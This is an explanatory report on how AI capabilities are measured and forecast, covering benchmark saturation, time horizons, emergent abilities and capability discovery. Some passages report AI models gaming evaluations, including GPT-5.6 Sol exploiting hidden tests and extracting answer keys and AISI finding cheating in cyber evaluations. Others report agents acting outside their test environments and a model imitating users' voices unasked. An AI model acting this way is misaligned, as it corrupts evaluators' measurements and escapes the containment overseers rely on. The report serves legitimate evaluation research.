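A benchmark is saturated when the leading models score so high that it no longer separates them. If one model solves 98 of 100 tasks and another solves 99, they differ by a single task, which may itself be faulty. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) cites a survey that found signs of saturation in nearly half of 60 widely used benchmarks.

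Researchers usually respond with a harder test. Grey and Segerie trace this habit to image recognition, where researchers moved from handwritten digits in 1998 to colour photographs in 2009, and then to ImageNet, with 1.2 million images in 1,000 categories. But 90% on the old test and 20% on the new one can't be plotted on the same graph, so measuring a long-term trend requires a scale that stays the same when tests are replaced.

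### Item response theory

Psychologists developed a method for this problem, item response theory, to compare people who had taken different exams. It gives every test-taker an ability and every task (or "item") a difficulty, both on one scale. In the simplest version, the probability that the test-taker solves the task is

P = 1/(1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty))).

When ability equals difficulty, P is 50%. A model with ability 3 has P = 1/(1 + e^(−1)), or about 73%, on a task of difficulty 2. The table compares this model with a weaker one on three tasks.

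| Difficulty of the task | Model with ability 2 | Model with ability 3 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 98.2% | 99.3% | 1.1 points |
| 2 | 50.0% | 73.1% | 23.1 points |
| 6 | 1.8% | 4.7% | 2.9 points |

The better model is one unit ahead in every row, but the difference is easy to see only on the middle task. A saturated benchmark consists of tasks like the one in the first row, which are too easy to show the difference clearly. A benchmark that is far too hard doesn't show it clearly either.

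Nobody knows the abilities or difficulties beforehand, so evaluators estimate them from a record of which model solved which task. A computer searches for the values that make this record most probable. Only the gap between ability and difficulty affects P, so the evaluators must also choose where to put zero on the scale. If a model solves every task, a higher ability always fits the record slightly better, so the record puts no upper limit on the model's estimated ability.

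Fuller versions of the formula account for the fact that some tasks separate strong from weak models more sharply than others, and for guessing. For example, P never falls below 25% on a multiple-choice question with four options. All these versions summarise a model's ability in the field with one number. This suits a model that is about equally good at everything in the field, but it hides large differences like those in OpenAI's research agents, which scored 79% on one kind of work and 25% on another.

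### The Epoch Capabilities Index

In the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI applies the same kind of curve to whole benchmarks. It estimates a capability value for each model together with a difficulty and a slope for each benchmark, using the models' scores. The slope describes how fast scores on a benchmark rise as capability rises.

The benchmarks do not all have to test the same models, as long as the sets of models they test overlap. Suppose an old model and a middle one both took an easy benchmark, and the middle model and a new one both took a hard benchmark. The middle model's two scores show how much harder the second benchmark is, which puts the old and new models on one scale even though they never took the same test. As old benchmarks saturate, differences between the leading models show up on newer ones instead.

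The index's points have no meaning outside its scale, so people mostly use it to measure rates of progress. The Russian technology site iXBT reports in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) that Epoch puts progress at 14 points a year since late 2024, while OpenAI's internal version of the index shows 16.4 points a year since August 2025. The two figures cover different periods and come from different versions of the index, so the gap is weak evidence that progress has sped up.

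Anthropic also has its own version of the index. METR examined the company's internal data for 11 weeks in 2026 and found that its models' scores had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (The Indian Express, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (Infobae, 2026) reports METR's reservations. The index covers tasks that are easy to verify, so it may exaggerate the real improvement, and growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast by comparison. Even a more sophisticated average cannot measure the kinds of work that none of its benchmarks cover.

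### METR's time horizon

METR's own scale uses an easily understood unit, the time a task takes a person. METR first estimates how long a human expert needs for each task in its collection, most of which concern software. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Marcus describes one of the longest tasks, in which a programmer has to write code that processes payments and catches duplicates arriving from different time zones and in different currencies. The specification is 3,000 words long, and the experts took an average of 23 hours and 37 minutes. Second Thoughts explains that METR's original collection also included 66 small steps that take a software developer between 1 and 30 seconds.

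METR then runs a model on the tasks and fits a curve that predicts success from human time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length at which this curve crosses 50%. If *t* is the human time and *h* is the horizon, the curve can be written as

P = 1/(1 + exp(−β(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*))).

This is the formula from item response theory, with the logarithm of human time in place of difficulty. The logarithm makes each doubling count equally, so the step from one minute to two is as large as the step from four hours to eight. The slope β measures how quickly success falls with each doubling.

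The 80% horizon is the length at which the same curve crosses 80%, and it is usually much shorter. In *tdko's Shortform*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, tdo (2025) quotes METR's first figures for GPT-5, which were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. These lengths imply a β of about 0.56. On that curve, GPT-5 would solve 98% of one-minute tasks and 26% of eight-hour tasks. Because success declines so gently with task length, the 80% horizon is less than a fifth of the 50% horizon. With a steeper curve, where β is 2, it would be about 85 minutes. The gap exists because human time predicts a model's success only loosely, and a model fails some short tasks while solving some long ones.

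A two-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean the model can do every job that takes a person under two hours. It also doesn't measure how long the model itself works.

The estimates depend on the collection of tasks. When METR (2026) introduced Time Horizon 1.1, which included a new collection and new testing software, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57% and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, although none of the models had changed.

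The scale may also be uneven. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI models on 228 tasks and estimated from the data how the time a task takes humans relates to its difficulty for models. Difficulty hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes. Moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If some doublings are much easier than others, a steady doubling time need not mean steady progress in ability.

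Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of workers. He objects that the people who supplied the human times were a small and unrepresentative group. He also quotes METR's own list of differences between its tasks and real ones: a computer marks every task, none involves working with other agents, resources are seldom scarce, and few tasks penalize a mistake. These objections are good reasons not to use a time horizon to forecast effects on jobs. They matter less when comparing two models that METR tested on the same tasks, because an error in the human times affects both.

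Saturation now affects this scale too. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, explains that METR, where she works, has few very long tasks and had to guess how long many of them would take a human. Its estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper end is high because the model solved some of the hardest tasks, leaving too few failures to locate the limit of its ability precisely. METR says measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks.

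### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR (2026) published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that produced three very different horizons from the same runs. The model had cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with its standard agent software. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its trial submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted source code that spelled out the expected answer.

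| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | About 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

Each treatment has a drawback. Counting cheating as failure assumes that the model couldn't have solved the task honestly, though nobody knows whether it could have. Counting it as success credits the model with writing a program when it found the answer key instead. Discarding these attempts fits Harding and Sharadin's account best, since a model that looks for the answer key is not trying to do the task. But it left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks, and the upper end of the interval is more than five years of full-time work.

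METR considers none of the three a robust measurement. It still judged that the model was not far beyond its competitors in software and research tasks, based on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied. It also suspects that the wording of prompts and instructions affects how often a model cheats, so different instructions might have narrowed the gap.

### Longer tasks and real work

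METR has since extended its collection. A November 2026 update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, adds in its full title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which draws on MIT Technology Review, says the update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but the models are weaker at tasks that call for judgment than at coding. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

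OpenAI's internal data also support this. OpenAI estimates that by October 2026 its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, success rose from 13% to 35%. This suggests a 50% horizon of a few hours at most on OpenAI's own work, whereas METR's lowest estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model, was over 11 hours. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses such data to argue that benchmark horizons greatly overstate what AI can do at work, and that the gap is growing.

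There is good evidence that a gap exists, since METR and its critics agree that models do better on tasks that are easy to mark. It is less certain that the gap is growing. According to iXBT, OpenAI cautions that its researchers may have changed which tasks they give to agents as the agents improved. If they now assign harder work, the success rates understate the agents' progress.

### What solved tasks still reveal

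Writing longer tasks is slow and expensive. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation*, published in October 2026, tries to get more information out of old tasks. When two models solve the same problem, their scores are identical, but their transcripts may differ. A transcript is the record of everything a model did to reach its answer, including its reasoning and tool use.

The researchers simulated saturation with benchmarks in science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity. To predict the abilities of models from one half-year, they used models from the previous half-year as a reference group. They treated a task as saturated if the three best reference models had all solved it. The prediction method used only correct solutions to these tasks. The researchers then used item response theory to measure each new model's true ability from its results on the remaining, harder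 tasks, and compared it with the prediction.

The best method was pairwise judging. A language model reads two correct transcripts for the same task, one from a new model and one from a reference model, and judges which came from the more capable model. It judges each pair in both orders, in case it is biased towards the transcript it reads first. Comparisons between reference models, whose abilities are known, show how to convert these verdicts into an ability score.

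Across 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026, pairwise judging had a mean squared error of 0.26, compared with 1.37 for the baseline, which used only the saturated scores. Taking square roots, a typical prediction was off by about 0.5 units of ability with pairwise judging and 1.2 with the baseline. If a model has an even chance of solving a task, an error of 0.5 units means predicting 62% instead of 50%, and an error of 1.2 units means predicting about 77%.

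The baseline was easy to beat, though. It assigned every new model the average ability of models from the previous six months, so it didn't account for continued improvement. A forecast that continued the trend would have been a harder test. When the researchers looked at each field separately, pairwise judging was significantly better than the baseline only in coding and cybersecurity.

Some of the useful information was in parts of the transcript that developers often keep private. Hiding the models' reasoning raised the error in coding from 0.18 to 0.62. Without the reasoning, the method still beat the baseline in coding on all six closed models tested, including GPT-5.6 Sol.

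The method failed badly on the first reasoning models, which developers had trained to work through a problem at length before answering. The researchers repeated the mathematics experiment for early 2025, with models from late 2024 as the reference group. The error was 0.24 for three new non-reasoning models but 6.20 for five reasoning models, whose measured ability the judge underestimated by 2.1 to 3.0 units. An evaluator relying on those estimates would predict a success rate of 31% to 52% on tasks that a model actually solves 90% of the time. Removing the reasoning text from the transcripts roughly halved the error, to 3.37, so the unfamiliar style of the transcripts was probably only part of the problem. Recalibrating the judge would require reasoning models of known ability, and measuring that ability would require harder tasks that were not yet saturated.

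## Emergent capabilities and whether they can be predicted

Developers would like to know what a large model will be able to do before they spend months training it. They can forecast one number fairly well, the pre-training loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text. The loss is the average of −ln *p* over all tokens in the text, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. It falls smoothly as developers add weights (also called parameters), data and computing power. The curves that describe this fall, called scaling laws, hold over more than seven orders of magnitude.

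Abilities are harder to forecast because a model's score on a task can stay at the level of guessing through several increases in size and then climb steeply. Researchers call such abilities emergent, but they use the word in at least four senses.

### Four senses of "emergent"

In the weakest sense, an ability is emergent if small models lack it and large models have it. Improvement can still be gradual, with success rates of 0%, 10%, 20% and 30% at four successive sizes, for example. Some researchers use the term to mean that the ability appears suddenly, or that nobody could have predicted when it would appear. Others mean that the larger model works differently inside, for example by computing sums instead of recalling memorised answers.

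An ability can be emergent in one of these senses but not another. A change can be sudden but predictable, as when water boils at a known temperature. A score can also rise slowly from a starting point that nobody predicted. And a model could switch from recalling answers to computing them for one kind of sum at a time, so that its score on a mixed arithmetic test rises gradually while its internal method changes completely.

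Some definitions of emergence combine suddenness and unpredictability. Google Research's *Characterizing Emergent Phenomena in Large Language Models* calls a task emergent when performance "unpredictably surges" from random to above-random at a specific scale. Unpredictability matters most for safety, because a developer can prepare for a sudden change if it knows when to expect it.

### Wei and colleagues' arithmetic curve

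Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) began the debate with *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They used the weakest definition of emergence, that an ability is emergent if smaller models don't have it and larger models do. They inferred that nobody could predict such an ability simply by extrapolating the performance of smaller models. This follows only if the score is all a forecaster can extrapolate, and much of the later dispute is about whether forecasters had anything else to extrapolate.

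"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" plots models' performance on arithmetic questions against the computation used to train them, counted in single arithmetic operations on a logarithmic scale. The questions come from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, and cover addition and subtraction of three-digit numbers and multiplication of two-digit numbers. The performance of OpenAI's GPT-3 models stays close to zero over several orders of magnitude of computation, then rises sharply at 2 × 10²² operations, which corresponds to a model with 13 billion parameters. The performance of Google's LaMDA models rises only at 10²³ operations and 68 billion parameters.

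The gap between the two families shows that an ability doesn't appear at a fixed model size, a point Wei and colleagues also make. On 14 BIG-Bench tasks, Google's PaLM beat chance with 62 billion parameters, while LaMDA with 137 billion and GPT-3 with 175 billion did not. The researchers suggest that better training data and a different architecture may explain the difference.

Training techniques can show the same pattern. In one experiment, training on tasks phrased as instructions made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at following new instructions, and improved this ability only at around 68 billion parameters. Other researchers soon found a similar improvement in an 11-billion-parameter model with a different architecture. A developer who judged the technique by its results on a small model would have wrongly concluded that it doesn't help large ones.

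The best evidence that these abilities surprised people is a failed forecast. Given only one solved example, GPT-3 could not beat chance on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers thought the architecture or the training objective might be the cause and suggested training a model of similar size with a different architecture. PaLM later beat chance with the same basic design and about eight times as much training computation as the largest GPT-3 model.

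### The mirage objection

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the jumps in capability come from the way researchers score the models' answers.

1. As models in a family grow, their probability of getting each token right rises smoothly and predictably.
2. Many benchmarks convert that probability into a score in a way that distorts its shape. Exact string match gives a point only if the whole answer is right. Multiple-choice grading gives a point only if the model puts the most probability on the right option, however narrow the margin.
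3. Test sets are often too small to distinguish a low success rate from zero, so small models look wholly incapable.
4. Researchers have tested few large models, so the points on the right of the graph are far apart.

They conclude that a score can appear to jump even though nothing in the models' outputs changed abruptly.

Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and earns a point only if every token is right. If each token is right with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of a point is *p*¹⁰.

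| Accuracy on each token | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.80 | 2 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 1 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 90% |

Raising per-token accuracy from 0.50 to 0.80 removes three wrong tokens from the average answer but raises the score by only 11 points, while going from 0.80 to 0.99 removes fewer than two and raises it by about 80. The third premise makes the early progress even harder to see, because the model in the first row has about a 91% chance of scoring zero on a test of 100 questions.

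Schaeffer and colleagues tested the argument on four GPT-3 models, which multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit numbers. They scored the same answers with two metrics. Under exact match, accuracy on the longer answers jumped as model size increased. Under token edit distance, which is roughly the number of tokens that must be changed to correct an answer, performance improved smoothly with size. When they added many more test questions, even the smallest model beat chance under exact match. For these tasks, the objection undermines even the weakest sense of "emergent", because the small models were not completely unable to do the arithmetic.

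They also looked at the jumps that other researchers had reported on BIG-Bench and found that over 92% appeared under exact string match or multiple-choice grading. BIG-Bench often scores a task in several ways, and the jumps did not show up under most of the other metrics, so the figure does not just reflect how common those two metrics are. When they rescored LaMDA's multiple-choice answers with a continuous metric, its jumps disappeared.

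### Whether the objection succeeds

The formula *p*¹⁰ assumes that errors are independent, and Schaeffer and colleagues admit that they aren't. A mistake in carrying a digit can spoil several digits at once. If the ten tokens were always all right or all wrong, a per-token accuracy of 80% would give a score of 80% instead of 11%, and there would be no distortion. Real answers fall between these two cases. The GPT-3 results support the formula as an approximation, since accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer.

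Multiplying per-token accuracies does not explain every steep curve, even when errors are independent. For per-token accuracy to rise from 0.80 to 0.99, the loss per token has to fall from 0.223 to 0.010, or about 22-fold. If that loss halved with every tenfold increase in parameters, raising the score on a ten-token answer from 11% to 90% would take a model about 30,000 times larger. So if the score rises that much within a single tenfold increase, the loss per token must have fallen much faster than in this example, though it may still have fallen smoothly.

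A more practical difficulty is knowing which smooth measure to follow. Token edit distance is an obvious choice once a large model has learned to add, because by then everyone knows that the ability exists and what the right answers look like. Before the objection appeared, Wei and colleagues had tried something similar by measuring the loss on the correct answers for six BIG-Bench tasks with sudden jumps. The loss improved even among small models whose scores were flat, but the researchers could not use it to predict the scale at which the scores would jump. To predict when a jump will happen, a forecaster also needs to know how low the loss must go.

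The objection also matters less to people who use the model's answers. A bank balance with one wrong digit is wrong, even if token edit distance gives it most of the credit. An attack on a computer usually works or fails. For such tasks, the rise from 11% to 90% is a real change in what people can do with the model, and exact match is the right metric. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the field, asks whether an ability that is sudden on one metric and gradual on another should count as emergent at all. That depends on what "emergent" means, because the ability can arrive suddenly for users and still be predictable for a developer who has been tracking a metric that improves gradually.

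*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) explains that Schaeffer and colleagues make a conditional argument. If people call an ability emergent because it is unpredictable, and another metric makes it predictable, that reason for the label no longer holds. Schaeffer and colleagues do not ask anyone to stop using all-or-nothing metrics. Schaeffer went further in Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage*, where he said there was no evidence that the whole was greater than the sum of its parts. His experiments can't establish that, because they examined only the models' outputs, and a model's internal method can change without a jump in its outputs.

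### Thresholds in the loss

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, found tasks on which jumps remain under continuous metrics, contrary to what the objection implies. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, saved a copy about every 43 billion tokens, and tested the copies on 12 benchmarks. They plotted each score against pre-training loss instead of model size.

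On all 12 benchmarks, the three models' scores followed the same curve as loss fell. A small model trained for a long time and a large model trained briefly got about the same score if they had the same loss. On eight of the benchmarks, including reading comprehension and common sense, scores rose steadily from the start. On the other four, models did no better than chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then improved. These four were MMLU and C-Eval, which are multiple-choice exams in English and Chinese respectively, and a set of school mathematics problems in each language.

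Du and colleagues rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous metrics. The probability the model gave to the right option also started to rise at about the same loss. The Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities for all the options, started to improve earlier. But a model can improve its Brier score just by becoming less confident in its guesses, even if it has learned nothing about the subject and gets no more questions right. On a question with four options, a model that is certain of a wrong answer has an error of 2 (1² + 1²), while a model that gives each option 25% has an error of 0.75.

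This is good evidence against the claim that metrics explain every jump, at least for multiple-choice exams. The researchers did not run the same check on the mathematics problems. They suspect that difficulty explains why some tasks have a threshold, since a reading test with a similar format to MMLU had none. They also compare the thresholds to "grokking", in which a small network memorises its training examples and much later abruptly learns the general rule. Grokking is the clearest case of a sudden change in method, but it doesn't show that the same thing happens at a loss of 2.2. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (Hong and Hong, 2025) reports an abrupt change in the words a model produces that the loss curve doesn't show, but this result comes from only one tiny model, trained on Shakespeare.

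Du and colleagues propose redefining an emergent ability as one that models with higher loss lack and models with lower loss have. This explains why a well-trained small model can outperform a larger one. But the definition can't be used to forecast an ability, because a developer whose models all had losses above the 2.2 threshold would see only flat performance. The threshold also doesn't carry over to other companies' models, since loss depends on the text and on how the developer splits it into tokens.

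### Luck in a single training run

Chance can also produce a jump. A number called the seed determines a network's random starting weights and the order of its training data. In *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models many times with different seeds on synthetic tasks, such as handling longer inputs than those in training. The models tended to learn a task either well or hardly at all, and larger models learned it well more often.

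Suppose 20% of training runs produce a model with some ability at one size, and 80% do at the next. A researcher who averages over many seeds sees steady improvement. A developer who trains one model of each size has a 64% chance (0.8 × 0.8) of seeing the smaller one fail and the larger one succeed, and would probably conclude that the ability had emerged between them. The largest models cost too much for developers to repeat the training and check. If large models also either gain an ability or fail to, depending on the seed, a forecaster could at best give a probability that the next model will have it.

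### Does reinforcement learning create abilities?

Much of the research above concerns pre-training, but developers now get many of their gains from the reinforcement learning that follows it. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model makes many attempts at problems with checkable answers, a program marks them, and training makes outputs like the successful ones more likely. Researchers disagree about whether this gives the model new abilities or makes existing ones reliable.

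Those who think reinforcement learning only brings out existing abilities argue that a model cannot earn a reward for a solution it never produces, so training can only strengthen what the model already does occasionally. They also have an experimental finding by Yue and colleagues, which Wang and colleagues summarise in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* After reinforcement learning, models solved more problems on the first attempt, but sometimes solved fewer than the original model when both had many attempts.

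Training can raise a model's success rate on a single attempt while reducing the number of problems it solves given many attempts. Suppose a model solves problem A in 30% of attempts and problem B in 5%. After training, it solves A in 95% of attempts and never solves B. Its average success rate on a single attempt rises from 17.5% to 47.5%. But with 100 attempts at each problem, the original model would almost certainly solve both, while the trained model would solve only A.

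Wang and colleagues disagree, and their experiment directly addresses the argument about rewards. They invented four systems of algebra, based on a coded number line, the rotors of an Enigma machine, knitting instructions and a Rubik's cube, so that the problems could not have appeared in pre-training data. They trained small Llama, Qwen and Gemma models only on one-step problems, then tested them on 800 problems with two to five steps. Of the problems that a model had failed in all 128 attempts before this training, 22.6% afterwards reached a success rate of 12.5%, the researchers' cut-off for capability. The average success rate on the problems that reached the cut-off was 60%.

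Their explanation uses the same arithmetic as the ten-token answer. In their five-step example, raising the success rate on each step from 30% to 70% raises the success rate for the whole problem from 0.24% (0.3⁵) to about 17% (0.7⁵), although nobody trained the model on five-step problems. Training rewarded individual steps, so the model never had to find a complete solution by chance.

Wang and colleagues call this a new capability, but their cut-offs depend on how many attempts a researcher can make. A model with a 0.24% success rate would succeed at least once in 2,000 attempts about 99% of the time, so a researcher who can make that many could say that the model already had the ability and that training made it reliable. For a researcher who can make only ten attempts, the ability is new. The second description fits the working definition of a capability better, because that definition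 requires reliable success, but it doesn't imply that the model acquired a new internal mechanism.

Reinforcement learning also made the Llama and Gemma models noticeably worse at some single steps they had previously done well, while the Qwen models mostly avoided this. Wang and colleagues attribute the losses to an objective that rewards the average over all problems, so a model can raise its average while getting worse at some of them. The experiment used models with at most 12 billion parameters and only 100 rounds of training, so it shows that new combinations of skills can arise through reinforcement learning, but not how often they do in the largest models.

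Success rates on whole problems closely followed the product of the success rates on their steps, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96. An evaluator who tests the steps separately may therefore be able to predict an ability while the model still fails every complete problem, provided the evaluator knows what the steps are and can score each one.

### What can be forecast now

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, used models that still perform at chance on a task to predict when the ability would emerge. They gave small models further training on the task, which made the ability appear at a smaller scale. The more examples they used, the smaller that scale was. They fitted a curve to this relationship and extended it back towards no extra training to estimate the scale at which an ordinary model would start to succeed. On four benchmarks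 where the answer was already known, they could in some cases accurately predict whether models trained with up to four times as much computation would beat chance.

*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method that uses an expert's worked solutions instead of the model's own. The researchers feed the model a solution and record which token it would have predicted at each point. A model that can't yet solve a problem may still assign a high probability to the expert's next step once it has read the earlier ones. The researchers combine ten measures of agreement, such as how often the expert's token is among the model's five most likely, with eight ways of weighting the tokens. This gives 80 proxy metrics, and the model only has to read each solution once.

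Patel and colleagues tested forecasts on saved copies of OLMo-3-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They fitted curves to the first 80,000 training steps and predicted the model's accuracy on ten multiple-choice benchmarks after 1.4 million steps, about 18 times as many. They compared their method with forecasts based on the loss on general web text and on the amount of training.

| Basis of the forecast | Average error (percentage points) | Largest error | Benchmarks on which it was best |
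|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with expert solutions | 2.4 | 6.9 | 5 |
| Loss on web text | 5.9 | 13.1 | 3 |
| Amount of training | 5.5 | 12.9 | 2 |

The new method was best on only half of the benchmarks. Its average error is lower mainly because it avoided the very large errors that the other two sometimes made. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, it was off by 0.3 points, while the forecast from loss was off by 9.4.

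The forecasts followed one model through one training run. The researchers have not shown that the curves hold from a small model to a larger one, which is the forecast a developer most needs. On hard reasoning tasks, they predicted only agreement with expert solutions, not accuracy. The average error was about 3% of the measure's range, over roughly four times the computation used to fit the curve. They did not test tasks in which a model uses tools or works through a long assignment. Earlier methods have a poor record even on ordinary benchmarks. Patel and colleagues cite a finding by Lourie and colleagues that only a minority of attempts to extrapolate task performance were reliable.

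A fourfold lead in compute is also short compared with the gaps in the original examples. GPT-3 could add three-digit numbers at 2.3 × 10²² operations but needed 3.1 × 10²³, over 13 times as many, to add numbers with four or five digits. PaLM succeeded on Word in Context with about eight times the compute at which GPT-3 had failed. In 2020, a method that worked only four times ahead would have missed both. These methods also all start from a chosen task, so none gives warning of an ability that nobody thought to look for.

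## Unplanned capabilities and how they are found

Evaluators can test only for abilities that somebody has thought of, and no list of tasks can be complete because a language model accepts any text. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) warn in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* that whole areas of competence can stay unknown until somebody happens to type an input that requires them. Even after training, a model's creators may be unaware of most of what it can do.

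### Unplanned but predictable

An ability that nobody aimed for may still be predictable. Ganguli and colleagues tested language models as recommendation systems, though nobody had built them for that purpose. Larger models did better, even with very few examples to learn from. The researchers present this as a case where performance on a task follows the smooth general improvement that comes with size, so a developer could have forecast it.

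They also describe the reverse case, a class of Google models built to write programs. The share of generated programs that solved a given problem rose from 6% to 13% as the models roughly doubled in size, from 68 to 138 billion parameters. It had hardly risen over the previous hundredfold increase in size. Although the models were built for this task, the smaller ones' results on this metric gave little sign of the jump.

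In the recommendation example, however, researchers had no scores to extrapolate from until Ganguli and colleagues ran their experiment. An ability can improve smoothly for years and still surprise people when someone first tests for it, so researchers have to find an ability before they can forecast it.

### Asking experts to explore

Developers can find unknown abilities by giving experts the model and letting them try things. OpenAI gave GPT-4o to more than 100 outside testers, who came from 29 countries and together spoke 45 languages, according to its *GPT-4o System Card* (2024). It asked them to carry out "exploratory capability discovery" and to look for new risks and weak safeguards. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025) reports that testers found GPT-4o, which can hold a spoken conversation, replying in an imitation of the user's voice. OpenAI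 strengthened its safeguards before release.

One such reply is enough to show that the model can imitate a voice. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) explains that a success sets a lower bound on what a system can do, but that it's unclear how far the ability carries over to other contexts. For example, the imitation doesn't show that GPT-4o could fool a bank's voice check. It also doesn't show how often the model imitates people unasked, which is a question about propensity. To answer such questions, OpenAI turns the risks its testers identify into structured measurements.

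Experts tend to look for capabilities in their own fields. A developer that recruits no chemists is unlikely to hear about an unexpected skill in chemistry. Expert probing therefore reduces the original problem but does not remove it, because the developer still has to think of the right field, though not the right test. If the experts find nothing, it is also hard to say how many of the model's capabilities they tested.

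Some developers make only vague commitments to this kind of search. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company 10% for open-ended red teaming by outsiders. The company had praised its network of experts for early insights into dangerous capabilities but had not committed to a process for finding kinds of risk its framework didn't list. The rating is based on written commitments, so the company's practice may be better than its score suggests.

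### Reading transcripts

Transcripts can reveal abilities that a test score doesn't reflect. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes a test in which models try to exploit known flaws in the Firefox browser. An older model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, did better after Anthropic removed the two most exploitable flaws, which should have made the test harder. After reading a few transcripts, staff hypothesised that Sonnet 4.6 could recognise the two best candidates but couldn't complete an attack with them, and that without them it explored the other flaws more thoroughly and had more success. If that is right, the original score understated what the model could do and didn't measure its ability to pick out the right flaws.

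The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all its evaluations of cyberattack ability. A cheating run and an honest one can get the same score, so evaluators have to look at what the model did. AISI has released two free tools, Inspect Scout and Transect, to help evaluators review long transcripts. In the summer of 2026, agents under cybersecurity evaluation, including some at AISI, acted outside their test environments. This is evidence that evaluations can reveal abilities they were not designed to measure. Anthropic cited such incidents when it raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low".

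Transcripts show only the abilities that a task gave the model occasion to use. A thousand transcripts of biology questions, for example, will probably contain no hacking. A model's written reasoning can also be an unreliable account of what it is doing. Anthropic admits that, late in its evaluation of Mythos Preview, it discovered oversights that had put it at risk of underestimating the model's capabilities and trusting the model's written reasoning too much.

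### Models that write the tests

Automated capability discovery uses one model to devise tests for another. Lu, Hu and Clune (2025), in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, call the first model the "scientist" and the second the "subject". Their program keeps an archive of tasks, which at first contains only trivial ones such as repeating a greeting. In each round, the scientist receives a random sample from the archive and writes a new kind of task as code, with instructions and a way to mark the answers. It corrects errors in its draft and adjusts the difficulty to the subject's performance. It discards the task if it is too similar to tasks already in the archive. The subject then attempts each remaining task several times. The program records a capability if the subject consistently succeeds and a failure if it consistently fails.

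Lu and colleagues ran 5,000 rounds with GPT-4o as both scientist and subject, which produced 1,330 new tasks at about ten cents each. GPT-4o solved a new version of a famous logic riddle with 17 clues. But when told to reverse the order of the words in a sentence, capitalise each word and replace "dog" with "cat", it failed to make the replacement.

To check the results, the researchers surveyed people, who judged 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid. Their verdicts on GPT-4o's answers mostly matched the automatic marking, with an F1 score of 0.86 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The automatic marking was slightly too generous, and agreement was lowest on the tasks people found very difficult. This weakness matters because surprising abilities are most likely to show up on hard tasks.

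One success that Lu and colleagues highlight looks doubtful for this reason. GPT-4o was asked to describe a solid from its front, side and top views. On the most obvious reading, the front view is 7 units tall and the side view is 5, so no such solid exists. GPT-4o described a pyramid, which the researchers present as surprisingly good spatial reasoning.

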